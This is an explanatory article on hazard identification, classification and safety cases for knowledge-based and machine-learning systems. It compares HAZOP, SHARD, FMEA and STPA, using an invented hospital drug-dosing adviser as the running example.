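# Hazard identification and classification in safety cases for knowledge-based and machine-learning systems

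## Hazards, hazard lists and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers prepare safety cases for systems that could injure or kill people if they failed, such as aircraft controls, nuclear shutdown systems and medical devices. A regulator or customer reads the case and decides whether to accept it. Most safety cases list the hazards, meaning the dangerous situations the system could get into, and show why the remaining risk from each one is acceptable. If a hazard is missing from the list, the case contains no argument about it, and a reader may be unable to tell that it was left out.

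Hazard identification means drawing up the hazard list, and classification means sorting its entries, for example by type of cause or by how bad the outcome could be. Engineers developed both practices for machinery and conventional software, and both become harder when a system contains AI. One kind of AI, the knowledge-based system, draws conclusions from explicitly written knowledge, usually rules; expert systems are the best-known examples. Another kind, the learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written instructions.

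### The dosing adviser

An invented example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A hospital uses a drug-dosing adviser, software that reads a patient's weight, kidney function and current drugs and recommends a dose of a newly prescribed drug. A clinician reviews the recommendation and confirms or changes it before anyone gives the drug. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so a dose that suits one adult can build up to a toxic level in another whose kidneys work poorly.

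The adviser exists in two versions. The first is a knowledge-based system with rules written by pharmacologists. One rule might halve the dose of a certain drug when kidney function falls below a threshold. The second is a model trained on the hospital's past prescriptions. It recommends doses like those that clinicians ordered for similar patients, and nobody wrote down what it should recommend.

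Three hazards will do for now:

- **Overdose:** a patient is about to receive a dose above the safe limit.
- **Undertreatment:** a patient is about to receive too little of a drug, or to be treated too late.
- **Interaction:** a patient is about to receive a drug that interacts with another one, without any warning.

In England, a real product of this type would come under two standards for health software. Manufacturers follow NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), usually known as DCB0129, and hospitals that deploy the product follow a companion standard, DCB0160. Both are under review, with comments due by 11 September 2026. One reason for the review, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, is that AI and machine learning bring risks that the current versions do not adequately address. Health bodies must for now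 "have regard to" the standards, but future revisions are likely to use newer legal powers that impose a duty to comply.

### From cause to harm

Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. The whole system includes the software, the clinician, the patient record and the ward's routines. A cause is a fault, gap or event that can lead to a hazard. A failure mode is a way a component can fail to do what is required of it.

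These terms often describe successive steps in a chain of events. Suppose the hospital laboratory changes its units for kidney function without telling the team that maintains the adviser, which is a cause. The adviser treats a poor result as normal and recommends the full dose, which is a failure mode. When a busy clinician confirms the dose, the system enters a hazardous state, because the patient is about to receive more than the safe limit. Harm occurs if a nurse gives the drug and the patient's kidneys fail. The chain can break at any step. A range check could reject the odd laboratory value, the clinician could notice the dose, or the patient could tolerate it.

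| Cause | Failure mode | Hazard | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory changes its units | The adviser recommends a full dose despite poor kidney function | Overdose | Kidney failure |
| The training data include few very heavy patients | The model recommends too small a dose for a heavy patient | Undertreatment | An infection spreads |
| The rule base has no entry for a newly licensed drug | The adviser gives no warning | Interaction | Internal bleeding |

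People who draw up hazard lists regularly list causes as hazards. A typical example is "the model drifts", which means that a model's recommendations fit its patients less and less well as the patients, the drugs or the ward's practice change. Drift could lead to overdose or undertreatment, or it could affect only cases where the clinician would have changed the dose anyway. Leveson and Thomas describe this mistake in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to the hazard-analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis. They say a hazard should refer to the overall system and never to an individual component, so "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" do not qualify. This rule matters because a team that starts from one component's faults tends to overlook other causes of the same danger. With "the model drifts" on the list, the dosing team might install a drift monitor and close the entry,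 while a mistyped patient's weight could still produce an overdose.

"Kidney failure" errs in the other direction, because it is a harm. Whether an overdose destroys a patient's kidneys depends on the patient's age and general health, and on how soon somebody notices. The hospital controls few of these things. It has much more control over whether the patient comes to the brink of receiving the dose at all. The *STPA Handbook* makes the point with a nuclear power plant, whose engineers cannot choose the wind direction but can do something about the release of radioactive material. (Kidney failure that a patient already has is another matter: it is one of the circumstances in which an ordinary dose becomes dangerous, and the adviser is supposed to take it into account.)

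Definitions of hazard vary. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety terms, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* also describes hazards as potential sources of harm. That wording is broad enough to include the drug itself, or the model. The state-based definition is more useful for writing a hazard list because it gives the writer a way to reject bad entries. Its users sometimes define losses more broadly, though. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) counts a failed mission as a loss alongside death, injury and pollution, so a satellite that cannot collect data would be in a hazardous state even if it endangers nobody.

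The *STPA Handbook* advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard should state what unsafe means. The overdose hazard comes close to breaking this rule with its "safe limit". That wording works only if the limit is a definite figure for each drug and type of patient, from a source other than the adviser. If the adviser's own rules set the limit, a wrong rule changes the limit along with the dose, and the hazard goes unnoticed. The handbook also suggests keeping the top-level list to about seven to ten hazards and splitting them into sub-hazards where necessary, because reviewers find it hard to see what is missing from a long list.

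A failure mode need not lead to a hazard, and a hazard can arise when no component has failed. If the adviser shows an error message for a routine drug, the clinician may look up the dose instead. But suppose a patient has lost 20 kilograms since the last weighing. The record returns the old weight, the adviser computes the correct dose for that weight, and the clinician confirms a recommendation that looks sensible. The patient is about to receive an overdose even though every component has worked as specified. An analysis limited to component failures would miss this hazard. A well-known equivalent in aviation is a crew unintentionally flying a working aircraft into the ground.

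### Risk and the two meanings of "safety"

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A hazard that rarely leads to harm may still carry a high risk if the harm is death. The hazard list is the set of hazards for one system in one use. For each hazard on the list, the team maintains an entry in a hazard log that records its causes, rating, controls, evidence and status. The entry for overdose might list the change of laboratory units as a cause and the clinician's confirmation as a control, cite a test of how often clinicians catch a wrong dose, and remain open until that test is finished.

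Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with automatic systems that protect people. Its standards, including the basic standard IEC 61508, define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. A dosing adviser with three known hazards can therefore count as safe if the risk from each is low enough for the hospital and its regulator to accept.

AI researchers often use the word "safety" more broadly. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Ladkin (2019) warned that "AI safety" people do not have the standards' definition in mind and sometimes confuse safety with reliability. He considers the standards' definition too indirect and would prefer something closer to the analysis and avoidance of harm, partly because some risks, such as that of a cyberattack, have no measurable probability. One substantive reason for the broader usage is that,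 as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, AI can take over activities that used to need human judgement, and failures there can damage personal wellbeing, relationships and society at large.

The difference affects what goes on a list. If the learned adviser recommended worse doses for one ethnic group, both traditions would object, since some of those patients would face overdose or undertreatment. If it gradually eroded junior doctors' ability to work out a dose themselves, many AI researchers would call that a safety problem straight away. A functional-safety engineer would first want to know which hazard it makes more likely. (There may well be one: a doctor who cannot estimate a dose is less likely to catch a wrong one.)

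### Why rules and learned models strain hazard analysis

Ordinary hazard analysis starts with a statement of what each function is supposed to do. Analysts then ask how the function could deviate from it, often using guide words such as "too much" or "too late". This requires fairly complete knowledge of correct behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the central requirement of conventional assurance is a near-complete understanding of how a system works and of its hazards.

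The rule-based adviser seems to meet that requirement, because a pharmacologist can read every rule, but rules can be missing or out of date. When a new drug comes onto the market, the adviser gives no warning about its interactions until someone adds rules for them. To the clinician, the lack of a warning looks the same as a finding that no interaction exists. Testing the software against its rules will not reveal the gap, because the software follows them correctly. The analysts would have to compare the rules with current medical knowledge, which is far larger than the rule base and keeps changing.

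The learned adviser often has no full specification to depart from. Nobody has written down the right dose for every combination of patient characteristics, such as a weight of 92 kilograms, half-normal kidney function and seven other prescriptions, and there would be little need to train a model if they had. The IET notes that conventional development works from the top down, whereas AI development tends to rely on the quality and completeness of data, and the resulting algorithm inherits the data's imperfections. Past prescriptions show what clinicians ordered, which is not always what patients needed. If the hospital has underdosed heavy patients for years, the model will learn to do the same, and it will score well when its developers test it against other prescriptions from the same hospital. Inspecting the model helps only to a limited extent because, as Bloomfield and Rushby observe,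 its inner workings are opaque.

Engineers can respond by surrounding the learned part with something simpler. The IET expects that many systems will need a rule-based layer to keep the AI component within safe limits, and Bloomfield and Rushby also favour such "guards". For the dosing adviser, the obvious guard is a table of maximum doses that blocks any higher recommendation. This would prevent many overdoses, but not undertreatment or interactions between drugs whose doses are each within their limits. The table is also written knowledge, so it can go out of date like any other rule.

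### What a safety case looks like

The hospital needs a safety argument as well as tests, because testing alone gives limited assurance that the adviser won't fail in future. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about even. Catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Similarly, ten thousand test cases without an overdose would give roughly even odds of getting through the next ten thousand recommendations without one, and a large hospital might reach that number quite quickly.

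Prior confidence greatly improves these odds. If engineers already have good reason to be, for example, 95 percent sure that a system contains no dangerous faults, then after *n* hours without failure they can predict about 10*n* more failure-free hours. A safety case sets out the reasons for that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that this improvement may not apply to systems with AI components, because the reasons depend on an understanding of the system that its developers may not have.

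Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering nonetheless recommend assurance cases, the wider family to which safety cases belong, for technologies with which there is little experience. Writing for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, they describe how each claim rests on narrower ones until the claims can be supported directly by evidence. For example, a product is safe only if, among other things, its electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. Each step may hold only under certain assumptions, such as that the user is experienced, and whoever writes the case should record them.

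Many safety cases present this structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols. A rectangle holds a goal, meaning a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how narrower claims support a broader one. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence. A box with rounded ends gives context, and ovals marked "A" and "J" hold assumptions and justifications. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by", and one with a hollow head means "in the context of". Four boxes are enough to start a case for the dosing adviser:

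| Box | Text | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The dosing adviser is acceptably safe for prescribing on adult wards | Top of the diagram |
| Strategy | Argument over each hazard on the list | Solid arrow from the top goal |
| Context | Hazard list: overdose, undertreatment, interaction | Hollow arrow from the strategy |
| Goal | The risk of overdose is acceptable | Solid arrow from the strategy |

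A complete diagram would also have goals for undertreatment and interaction beside the last one, and each of the three would lead down to evidence such as test results. The phrase "on adult wards" is part of the operating context, which is the set of users, conditions and tasks that the safety case covers. A children's ward would need its own case.

The hazard list enters this argument as context, so the argument takes it as given and depends on it being complete. In one example from the working group's standard, a strategy of eliminating all hazards carries the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". The standard defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. Another example, for an insulin pump, marks the list of credible hazards as needing a separate argument for confidence in it. The notation cannot provide that confidence. For example, the adviser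 does not read allergies, and none of the three hazards covers patients who are allergic to the recommended drug, but the diagram is still well formed.

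## Finding the hazards step by step

The dosing adviser's list leaves out patients who are allergic to the recommended drug. A more imaginative team might have thought of them, but a hospital can't rely on imagination alone, so engineers use set procedures that make a team consider each part of a system in turn. The procedures differ in detail, but most teams need to do the following, roughly in this order:

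1. Fix the system boundary and the operating context.
2. List the functions and the people involved.
3. Choose a method, or more than one.
4. Run the analysis sessions.
5. Separate the hazards from their causes.
6. Merge duplicates.
7. Record what the team excluded, and why.

Teams often go round more than once, because a session may turn up a person or a function that nobody had listed.

Most projects begin with a checklist of hazards already known in their field, according to Pumfrey's (1999) doctoral thesis at the University of York, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*. British Aerospace kept such lists for a range of aircraft types, and a new project would usually add only a few entries. The Eurofighter, for example, added the hazards of controlling an aerodynamically unstable aircraft. The dosing team could begin with the hospital's reports of medication incidents,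 where allergic reactions would probably appear early.

### The boundary, the functions and the people

The system boundary separates what the team will examine, and can change, from what it takes as given. The dosing team should put the clinician, the patient record and the ward's routines inside it, because overdoses and missed doses often come from how these interact. The laboratory could go on either side. If it is inside, the team examines how laboratory staff announce a change of units. If it is outside, the team has to record its assumption that results arrive in the agreed units, and somebody has to check periodically that they do.

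The operating context matters just as much. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) puts it first in an eight-phase process for autonomous systems. In the paper's example, the same humanoid robot would present different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory. In complex surroundings, McDermid and colleagues think hazards can realistically be identified only scenario by scenario, so the team has to show that it has considered enough scenarios. For the dosing adviser, these might include an unconscious new patient whose weight nobody knows, a transfer from intensive care, and a temporary doctor's first night shift. McDermid and colleagues also think it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within its intended context. The dosing team should therefore consider what happens when a 14-year-old spends a night on an adult ward because the children's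 ward is full.

The next step is to list the system's functions. The adviser reads the record, calculates a dose, checks for interactions, displays a recommendation and stores a copy. Pumfrey recommends that the designer talk the analysts through each function, including how it should behave during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and recovery from errors. On a ward, that would include the first few minutes after the record system comes back from an outage, when recent results may still be missing.

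The list of people should cover more than the system's users. It includes the clinician, the nurse who gives the drug and the patient, but also the pharmacists who maintain the rules, the laboratory staff and whoever retrains the learned version.

### Guide words: HAZOP and SHARD

ICI, a British chemicals company, developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the mid-1960s to improve the designs of new plants. About six people meet, including the designers, the engineers who will install, run and maintain the plant, and at least one independent expert. A leader chairs the meeting and a recorder takes notes.

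The team takes one pipeline at a time and combines a guide word with each physical property of the flow, such as its pressure or temperature. Pumfrey gives seven standard guide words: "none", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "other than" and "reverse". "More" applied to temperature means that the liquid is too hot, and "as well as" can mean that it contains an impurity. For each such deviation, the team looks for causes and works out the consequences. In one example, the team applies "none" to a hydrocarbon feed and considers an empty storage tank or a failed pump as the cause. Either would starve the reactor and let polymer form in a heat exchanger, so the team asks for a low-level alarm. A deviation counts as a safety problem only if it has a plausible cause and a hazardous effect.

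HAZOP works well when people from several disciplines can draw the system as a set of flows and agree on its intended behaviour. The method takes a lot of skilled people's time.

Software has no pressure or temperature, so Pumfrey developed a variant called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). Its analysts study the information that passes between components. They treat each communication as a service that should deliver a particular value at a particular time, which can go wrong in five ways:

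- **Omission:** the communication does not happen.
- **Commission:** a communication happens when nobody wanted it.
- **Early:** it happens too soon, either by the clock or relative to another event.
- **Late:** it happens too late, in the same two senses.
- **Value:** it carries the wrong information.

The table below applies these guide words to one flow in the dosing adviser, the recommendation it sends to the clinician's screen. Omission and value have two rows each because each suggests more than one deviation.

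| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Hazard | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission (total) | No recommendation appears | The record holds no kidney result, and the adviser stops without a message | Undertreatment | The clinician can work out a dose by hand |
| Omission (partial) | A dose appears without an interaction warning | The rule base has no entry for a newly licensed drug | Interaction | None |
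| Commission | The same recommendation appears twice, and the clinician confirms both | The screen reloads after a network fault | Overdose | The pharmacy system flags duplicate orders |
| Early | The recommendation appears before today's kidney result arrives | The adviser uses the last stored result | Overdose | The screen shows the date of the result |
| Late | The recommendation appears an hour after the dose was due | The server slows down during morning ward rounds | Undertreatment | None |
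| Value (too high) | The dose is 2.2 times the right one | The record holds a weight in pounds, and the adviser reads it as kilograms | Overdose | The clinician reviews the dose |
| Value (too low) | The dose is too small for a very heavy patient | The learned model has seen few such patients | Undertreatment | The clinician reviews the dose |

Some deviations fit more than one guide word. The missing interaction warning could go under "value", since the clinician receives a recommendation with the wrong content. Pumfrey says the choice does not matter as long as analysts treat similar cases alike. If a guide word makes no sense for a flow, analysts should write "not applicable" and keep the row.

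SHARD analysts work backwards from the system's outputs to its inputs. This saves effort, because software can contribute to a hazard only through its outputs. Suppose the adviser also sends monthly usage figures to the hospital's IT department. If no error in those figures could endanger a patient, the parts of the software that produce only those figures need little more than a note recording this. Working backwards also makes the effects of a deviation easier to state. Pumfrey found that analysts could usually suggest causes for a deviation but struggled to describe its effects, except at the outputs, where the effect on the outside world was fairly obvious.

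There is one more step, which teams can easily skip. Before using any guide words, SHARD analysts check whether the *intended* behaviour is safe, because the specification may itself be wrong. This is how the dosing team would find the allergy problem. The adviser was never meant to read allergies, so ignoring them is no deviation from its design, and a strict search for deviations would pass over it. The check adds a fourth hazard to the list:

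- **Allergy:** a patient is about to receive a drug to which they are allergic.

The evidence that SHARD works comes mostly from Pumfrey's own case studies and a few industrial trials. In one, participants in an initial meeting about the controls that stop a frigate from firing two missiles at once quickly identified problem areas that the manufacturer had already found by other means. This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about problems that both analyses missed. In another, British Aerospace Airbus engineers applied SHARD to a partly completed design and found a problem that the project team had discovered only when it tested the equipment. The analysis cost less than one twenty-fifth as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the figures, and thinks SHARD costs about as much as other methods.

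### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the known ways each component can fail, then trace the effect of each failure on the subsystem and on the whole system. Pumfrey's example is a car's speed sensor. If the sensor sends no signal, the control unit calculates a speed of zero. An automatic gearbox might then select too low a gear, which could lock the wheels.

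One component of the dosing adviser is the link that carries laboratory results. It might send nothing, repeat an old result or drop a decimal point. A dropped decimal point could turn a kidney function of 9.5 into 95, a normal value. The adviser would then recommend a full dose for a patient whose kidneys have almost stopped working.

Analysts disagree about whether FMEA belongs in safety work. Pumfrey reports Leveson's claim that it is essentially a reliability method, and agrees about some versions, such as purely quantitative ones. He defends others as safety analyses, and thinks their main use is to confirm, late in a design, that a system meets requirements engineers set earlier. FMEA suits components with a known history of failure, such as sensors, pumps and data links. It is a poor way to start a hazard list because it would miss cases like the outdated weight, where no component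 fails.

It also depends on knowing the failure modes in advance, which is difficult for a neural network. McDermid and colleagues still include a bottom-up phase in their process, and extend it to failures of learned components such as misclassifications and missed objects. These categories describe only the output, so the dosing team could similarly include "dose too high for patients with poor kidneys" without knowing what inside the model would cause it.

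### STPA and the clinician who stops checking

Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treat safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which represents the state of that process. If the model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even if nothing has broken.

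Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft landing on its legs. The legs vibrate as they deploy, producing a signal that normally indicates touchdown. The computer registers a touchdown and disables the thrusters while the spacecraft is still in the air, and it crashes.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes four steps in STPA. First, the analysts define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses and hazards. Second, they model the control structure in a diagram that shows who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. Third, they identify unsafe control actions, which will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Finally, they work out loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or how somebody could fail to carry out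 a correct one.

In the dosing system, one controller is the clinician, and one control action is confirming a recommended dose. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

| Way of being unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | The clinician leaves the recommendation for a severely infected patient unconfirmed | Undertreatment |
| The controller takes the action | The clinician confirms a full dose for a patient whose kidneys failed overnight | Overdose |
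| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The clinician confirms before anyone has recorded the drugs that the patient takes at home | Interaction |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The confirmed order repeats daily after the patient's kidney function has fallen | Overdose |

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a survey by Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), reports that the *STPA Handbook* treats these four categories as complete. The resulting list can still be incomplete, because the analysts have to think of the contexts themselves, such as patients taking drugs at home.

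STPA adds most to the SHARD table through its loss scenarios. For example, a clinician might confirm a full dose for a patient whose kidneys failed overnight because the screen shows yesterday's result. The clinician may also have confirmed several hundred recommendations without finding a mistake, and may no longer read them closely because their process model now includes the belief that the adviser is always right. The adviser's good record is then part of the cause, and every component may have worked well for months.

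This weakens much of the SHARD table, because four of its five existing safeguards depend on the clinician noticing something or working something out. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, warn against assuming that human supervision will correct an AI system's errors. They write that supervisors are often ineffective because they come to depend on the automation, tire of watching it or lose skills through lack of practice. They consider these problems manageable, but only for people who know how they arise in the particular system. In the hospital, this would mean testing whether clinicians catch planted errors both in their first week with the adviser and after six months.

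The other kind of loss scenario begins with a correct action. The clinician reduces the dose, but the nurse is working from a list printed an hour earlier and prepares the old dose.

A SHARD team could have found some of this by treating the clinician's order as another information flow. But the guide words would not have led them as directly to what the clinician believes, and Pumfrey listed integrating human factors into SHARD as future work. STPA is therefore a good choice when people and software share control, or when the danger comes from interactions between parts that are each working correctly.

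### Choosing between the methods

The *STPA Primer*, an introductory guide by advocates of the method, states that STPA identifies more causes than traditional techniques, and that many of these causes involve no failure. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, cite an earlier comparison to support their view that HAZOP is easier to conduct and communicate than STPA. A year later, several of the same researchers extended STPA, which they called arguably more effective for complex systems.

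A team with enough time should probably use more than one method. *Information System Hazard Analysis* (Mason-Blakley, 2017) applied three analyses to a generic insulin pump, covering chains of events, faults in components and faults in processes. The component analysis drew on a published failure-mode study, and the process analysis drew on HAZOP. No two sets of results correlated. This was only one device, and two analyses can appear unrelated simply because their findings differ in wording or level of detail, but the result is still a reason to doubt that any single method would have produced a full list.

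A reasonable combination for the dosing adviser would be SHARD for everything it displays, STPA for the clinician and the nurse, and FMEA for the links to the laboratory and the patient record. If there is time for only one method, STPA would be a sensible choice, because the adviser affects a patient only after a person acts on its recommendation.

### Adapting the methods to learned components

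The methods so far deal with a system in use. Many of the causes of a learned component's errors lie further back, in its data and training. In their HAZOP-like method, Qi and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis at three levels: the whole system, the machine-learning lifecycle (data collection, labelling, settings and deployment) and the inside of the model. They keep some traditional guide words with altered meanings, so that "less" refers to too little data instead of too little water. They also add five new ones:

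- **Wrong:** a setting or data value is wrong.
- **Invalid:** a data value or flow is invalid, perhaps because it conflicts with another component.
- **Incomplete:** a data value is incomplete.
- **Perturbed:** an outside attacker has altered the data.
- **Incapable:** nobody can label part of the data.

The example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-detection model to find a dock. The published system-level results contain three hazards: an erratic trajectory, insufficient power and loss of communication. At the lifecycle level, "wrong" applied to labelling leads to low prediction accuracy. Inside the model, "wrong" applied to extracting image features leads to wrong outputs. One possible cause is that a developer chose an unsuitable filter size.

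Qi and colleagues call the findings at the two lower levels "latent hazards", since they cannot directly lead to harm. Many of them are causes in the sense used here, and a dosing team should record them that way. Applied to the learned version of the adviser, the new guide words might produce these entries:

| Stage | Guide word | Deviation | Hazard it could contribute to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Incomplete | The past prescriptions leave out extra doses that doctors ordered by telephone | Undertreatment |
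| Labelling | Wrong | The data include overdoses that a pharmacist later corrected, marked as correct doses | Overdose |
| Labelling | Incapable | Nobody can say which dose was right for patients who moved to another hospital | Overdose or undertreatment |
| Training | Wrong | The training penalises doses that are too high and too low equally, although overdose is far more dangerous for this drug | Overdose |
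| Inference (use on a patient) | Invalid | The recorded weight conflicts with the weight on the nurse's chart | Overdose or undertreatment |
| Inference (use on a patient) | Perturbed | A member of staff alters a record to obtain extra painkillers | Overdose |

Qi and colleagues assume that problems are easier to mitigate at the higher levels, and allow a team to stop before the third level if it has found and mitigated all the hazards above it. This is convenient for a hospital that buys its model from a supplier and can't look inside it, but the hospital must still judge when it has found every hazard, which is the hardest part of the exercise. Tracing a finding from one level to another is also an unsolved problem. Qi and colleagues suggest matching the guide words, but admit this works only if analysts use identical words for related problems. They also sketch a probability network with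 illustrative numbers, but leave its practical use as an open challenge.

Qi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two included the development process in the control structure, and the rest covered only operation. Most often the papers studied road vehicles. Only one concerned digital health, so there is little experience with systems like the dosing adviser.

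DeepSTPA, their own extension of STPA, treats developers as controllers whose decisions can be unsafe. They tried it on an emergency-braking system that learns by trial and error in simulation, earning a numerical reward for good decisions. The paper presents five unsafe control actions. Two are human errors during development: a reward function that leaves out some of the system's goals, and a wrong training setting. Another is the braking component failing to provide the correct signal, which ordinary STPA would also find. The other two are inside the neural network.

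Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and ordinary STPA as "partial", but rate DeepSTPA higher in cost and difficulty. These are the designers' own ratings, and a diagram with more control actions will almost inevitably yield more unsafe ones. Many of the additions are new causes of a danger already on the list. For example, several training settings can each cause poor braking, which can lead to a collision. Identifying these causes is still useful to the developer, who can correct the setting before anybody drives the car.

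McDermid and colleagues analyse errors in the system's picture of the world separately from decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. This distinction may be more useful for a small team. For the dosing adviser, a wrong patient weight belongs to the first analysis. An unsuitable dose for a patient whose details are all correct belongs to the second, and better data entry will not prevent it.

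More recent work applies STPA beyond vehicles and robots. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses it on software that contains machine learning, starting from the people affected and what they value. One of its examples of an unsafe control action is an output check that suppresses correct answers. In the dosing adviser, a table of maximum doses meant to prevent overdose could similarly cause undertreatment by blocking an unusually high dose that a patient needs.

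*E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA to assess the ethics of AI systems, and counts unfairness and reputational damage as losses. A hospital could adopt this broader definition of loss, but it should decide before the sessions begin. Otherwise the analysts may spend time arguing about whether damage to the hospital's reputation belongs in an analysis of hazards to patients.

### Running the sessions and tidying the results

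Two people may be enough for a software analysis, but one is usually too few. When researchers in Pumfrey's case studies worked alone, they made much less progress per hour, ran out of ideas or got lost in detail, and doubted their own results. In the best pair, one person knew the application and the other knew computer systems. The dosing team would want a clinician who works on the wards and somebody who knows how the adviser was built.

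The team should analyse one fixed version of the design. In one of Pumfrey's case studies, the final analysis did not fully match any version, and several drafts contained contradictions. With a learned component, the fixed version includes the trained model and its data. If the supplier retrains the model between sessions, the team needs to check whether its earlier findings still apply.

A session produces a mixture of causes, failure modes, hazards and harms. Suppose the dosing team's notes contain these four entries:

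- "Weight in pounds"
- "Screen reloads and sends the order twice"
- "Dose too high for the patient's kidneys"
- "Kidney failure"

Only the third comes close to being a hazard, and it belongs under overdose. The first two are causes of overdose, and the fourth is a harm. Sorting the entries this way also removes most duplicates, because many differently worded notes describe the same dangerous state. The team should keep each cause when it merges entries, since a check that catches a weight in pounds won't catch a duplicate order. If two groups of causes need quite different controls, the team can split the hazard into sub-hazards such as "single dose too large" and "dose given twice".

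Qi and colleagues suggest that a hazard that appears at several points in the analysis may occur more often and so deserve higher priority, once analysts have considered its severity. The number of appearances is an uncertain guide, though, because it also depends on how finely the team divided the system. Splitting the laboratory link into three components could triple the entries for overdose without changing the danger.

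Finally, the team records what it left out. HAZOP teams once wrote down only the hazardous deviations, but according to Pumfrey most now record every deviation they discuss, with a reason for accepting each one that they consider harmless. In a short Japanese note on STPA, 向山 (2025) similarly allows analysts to drop an unsafe control action that clearly cannot occur, provided they write down why. An entry for the dosing adviser might read:

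> Commission: a recommendation appears for a patient whom nobody is treating. This deviation is excluded because the adviser runs only when a clinician opens the prescribing screen. It should be reconsidered if the hospital introduces automatic recommendations.

The last sentence is valuable because the reason for an exclusion can stop being true. Pumfrey recommends looking briefly at the effects of a deviation even when nobody can think of a cause, in case one is found later. For a learned component, failing to find a plausible cause is rarely a good reason to exclude a wrong value, because the model might recommend ten times the usual dose even if nobody knows why it would.

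### Signs of a poor analysis

A reviewer can spot some weak analyses without repeating them, for example when hazards are worded as component faults, such as "sensor failure" or "model error". *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives faulty information from a machine-learning system as an example of a hazard, which is defensible if the software is the whole system under study. For the dosing adviser, faulty information would be a failure mode, and the hospital would learn little from it about which patients were in danger.

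Another sign is that the model of the system includes no people, or includes them only as safeguards, with "clinician reviews" beside every dangerous deviation and no analysis of how the review could fail. The analysis should include each person's actions, the information they rely on and at least one way they could act wrongly while doing their best.

The reviewer should also look for a hazardous situation in which everything works as specified. The dosing adviser has at least two, because it ignores allergies by design and can calculate a dose correctly from an out-of-date weight. If the analysis contains nothing of this kind, the team probably compared the system's behaviour with its specification and never questioned the specification. The team could hold one more session to ask which patients could still receive the wrong treatment on an ordinary day on the ward when the software has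 no faults.

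## Hazard lists for knowledge-based systems, 1988 to 2003

By the late 1980s, developers were building expert systems for fields such as medicine and industrial process control, where a bad decision can injure people. Much of the early writing on the safety of these systems contains no hazard list in the sense used here. Different authors instead classified system requirements, legal defects, faults in the rules or whole applications. Developers who followed this work still had to identify the hazards themselves, but several of its ideas make that easier.

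### How badly can it fail?

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, reviewed quality assurance for AI software for NASA, which was interested in expert systems that could help airline crews diagnose faults. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988), he observed that such software generally had no written requirements, so its users might not notice when it failed. Almost any output could look reasonable at the time, and an error might be discovered only when a pathologist performed an autopsy or a mechanic took an engine apart.

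Rushby proposed separating service requirements from competency requirements. Service requirements cover things like input formats and speed, which engineers can specify and test as they would for any other software. Competency requirements concern the system's knowledge and skill, and he divided them into two kinds. *Desired competency* is how well the system should perform, usually compared with a human expert, and *minimum competency* is the worst performance allowed. He thought that minimum competency requirements would have much in common with safety specifications, and that the acceptance of AI software for critical work might depend on them.

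His example was an SRI program that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. It is hard to define the best loading plan, and harder still to prove that a given plan is the best. But if the crew is going to drop the load by parachute, the aircraft has to stay balanced as heavy equipment moves inside it and leaves. A second program can calculate the centre of gravity at each stage and reject any plan that would upset the balance, without having to judge whether the plan is otherwise good.

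The dosing team could turn each hazard on its list into a minimum requirement in the same way:

| Hazard | Minimum competency requirement | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | The adviser never recommends more than the maximum dose for the drug and type of patient | The drug manufacturer's limits |
| Undertreatment | The adviser never recommends less than the lowest effective dose without a warning | A published dosing guide |
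| Interaction | The adviser always warns about a pair of drugs that appears on the interaction list | A national interaction list |
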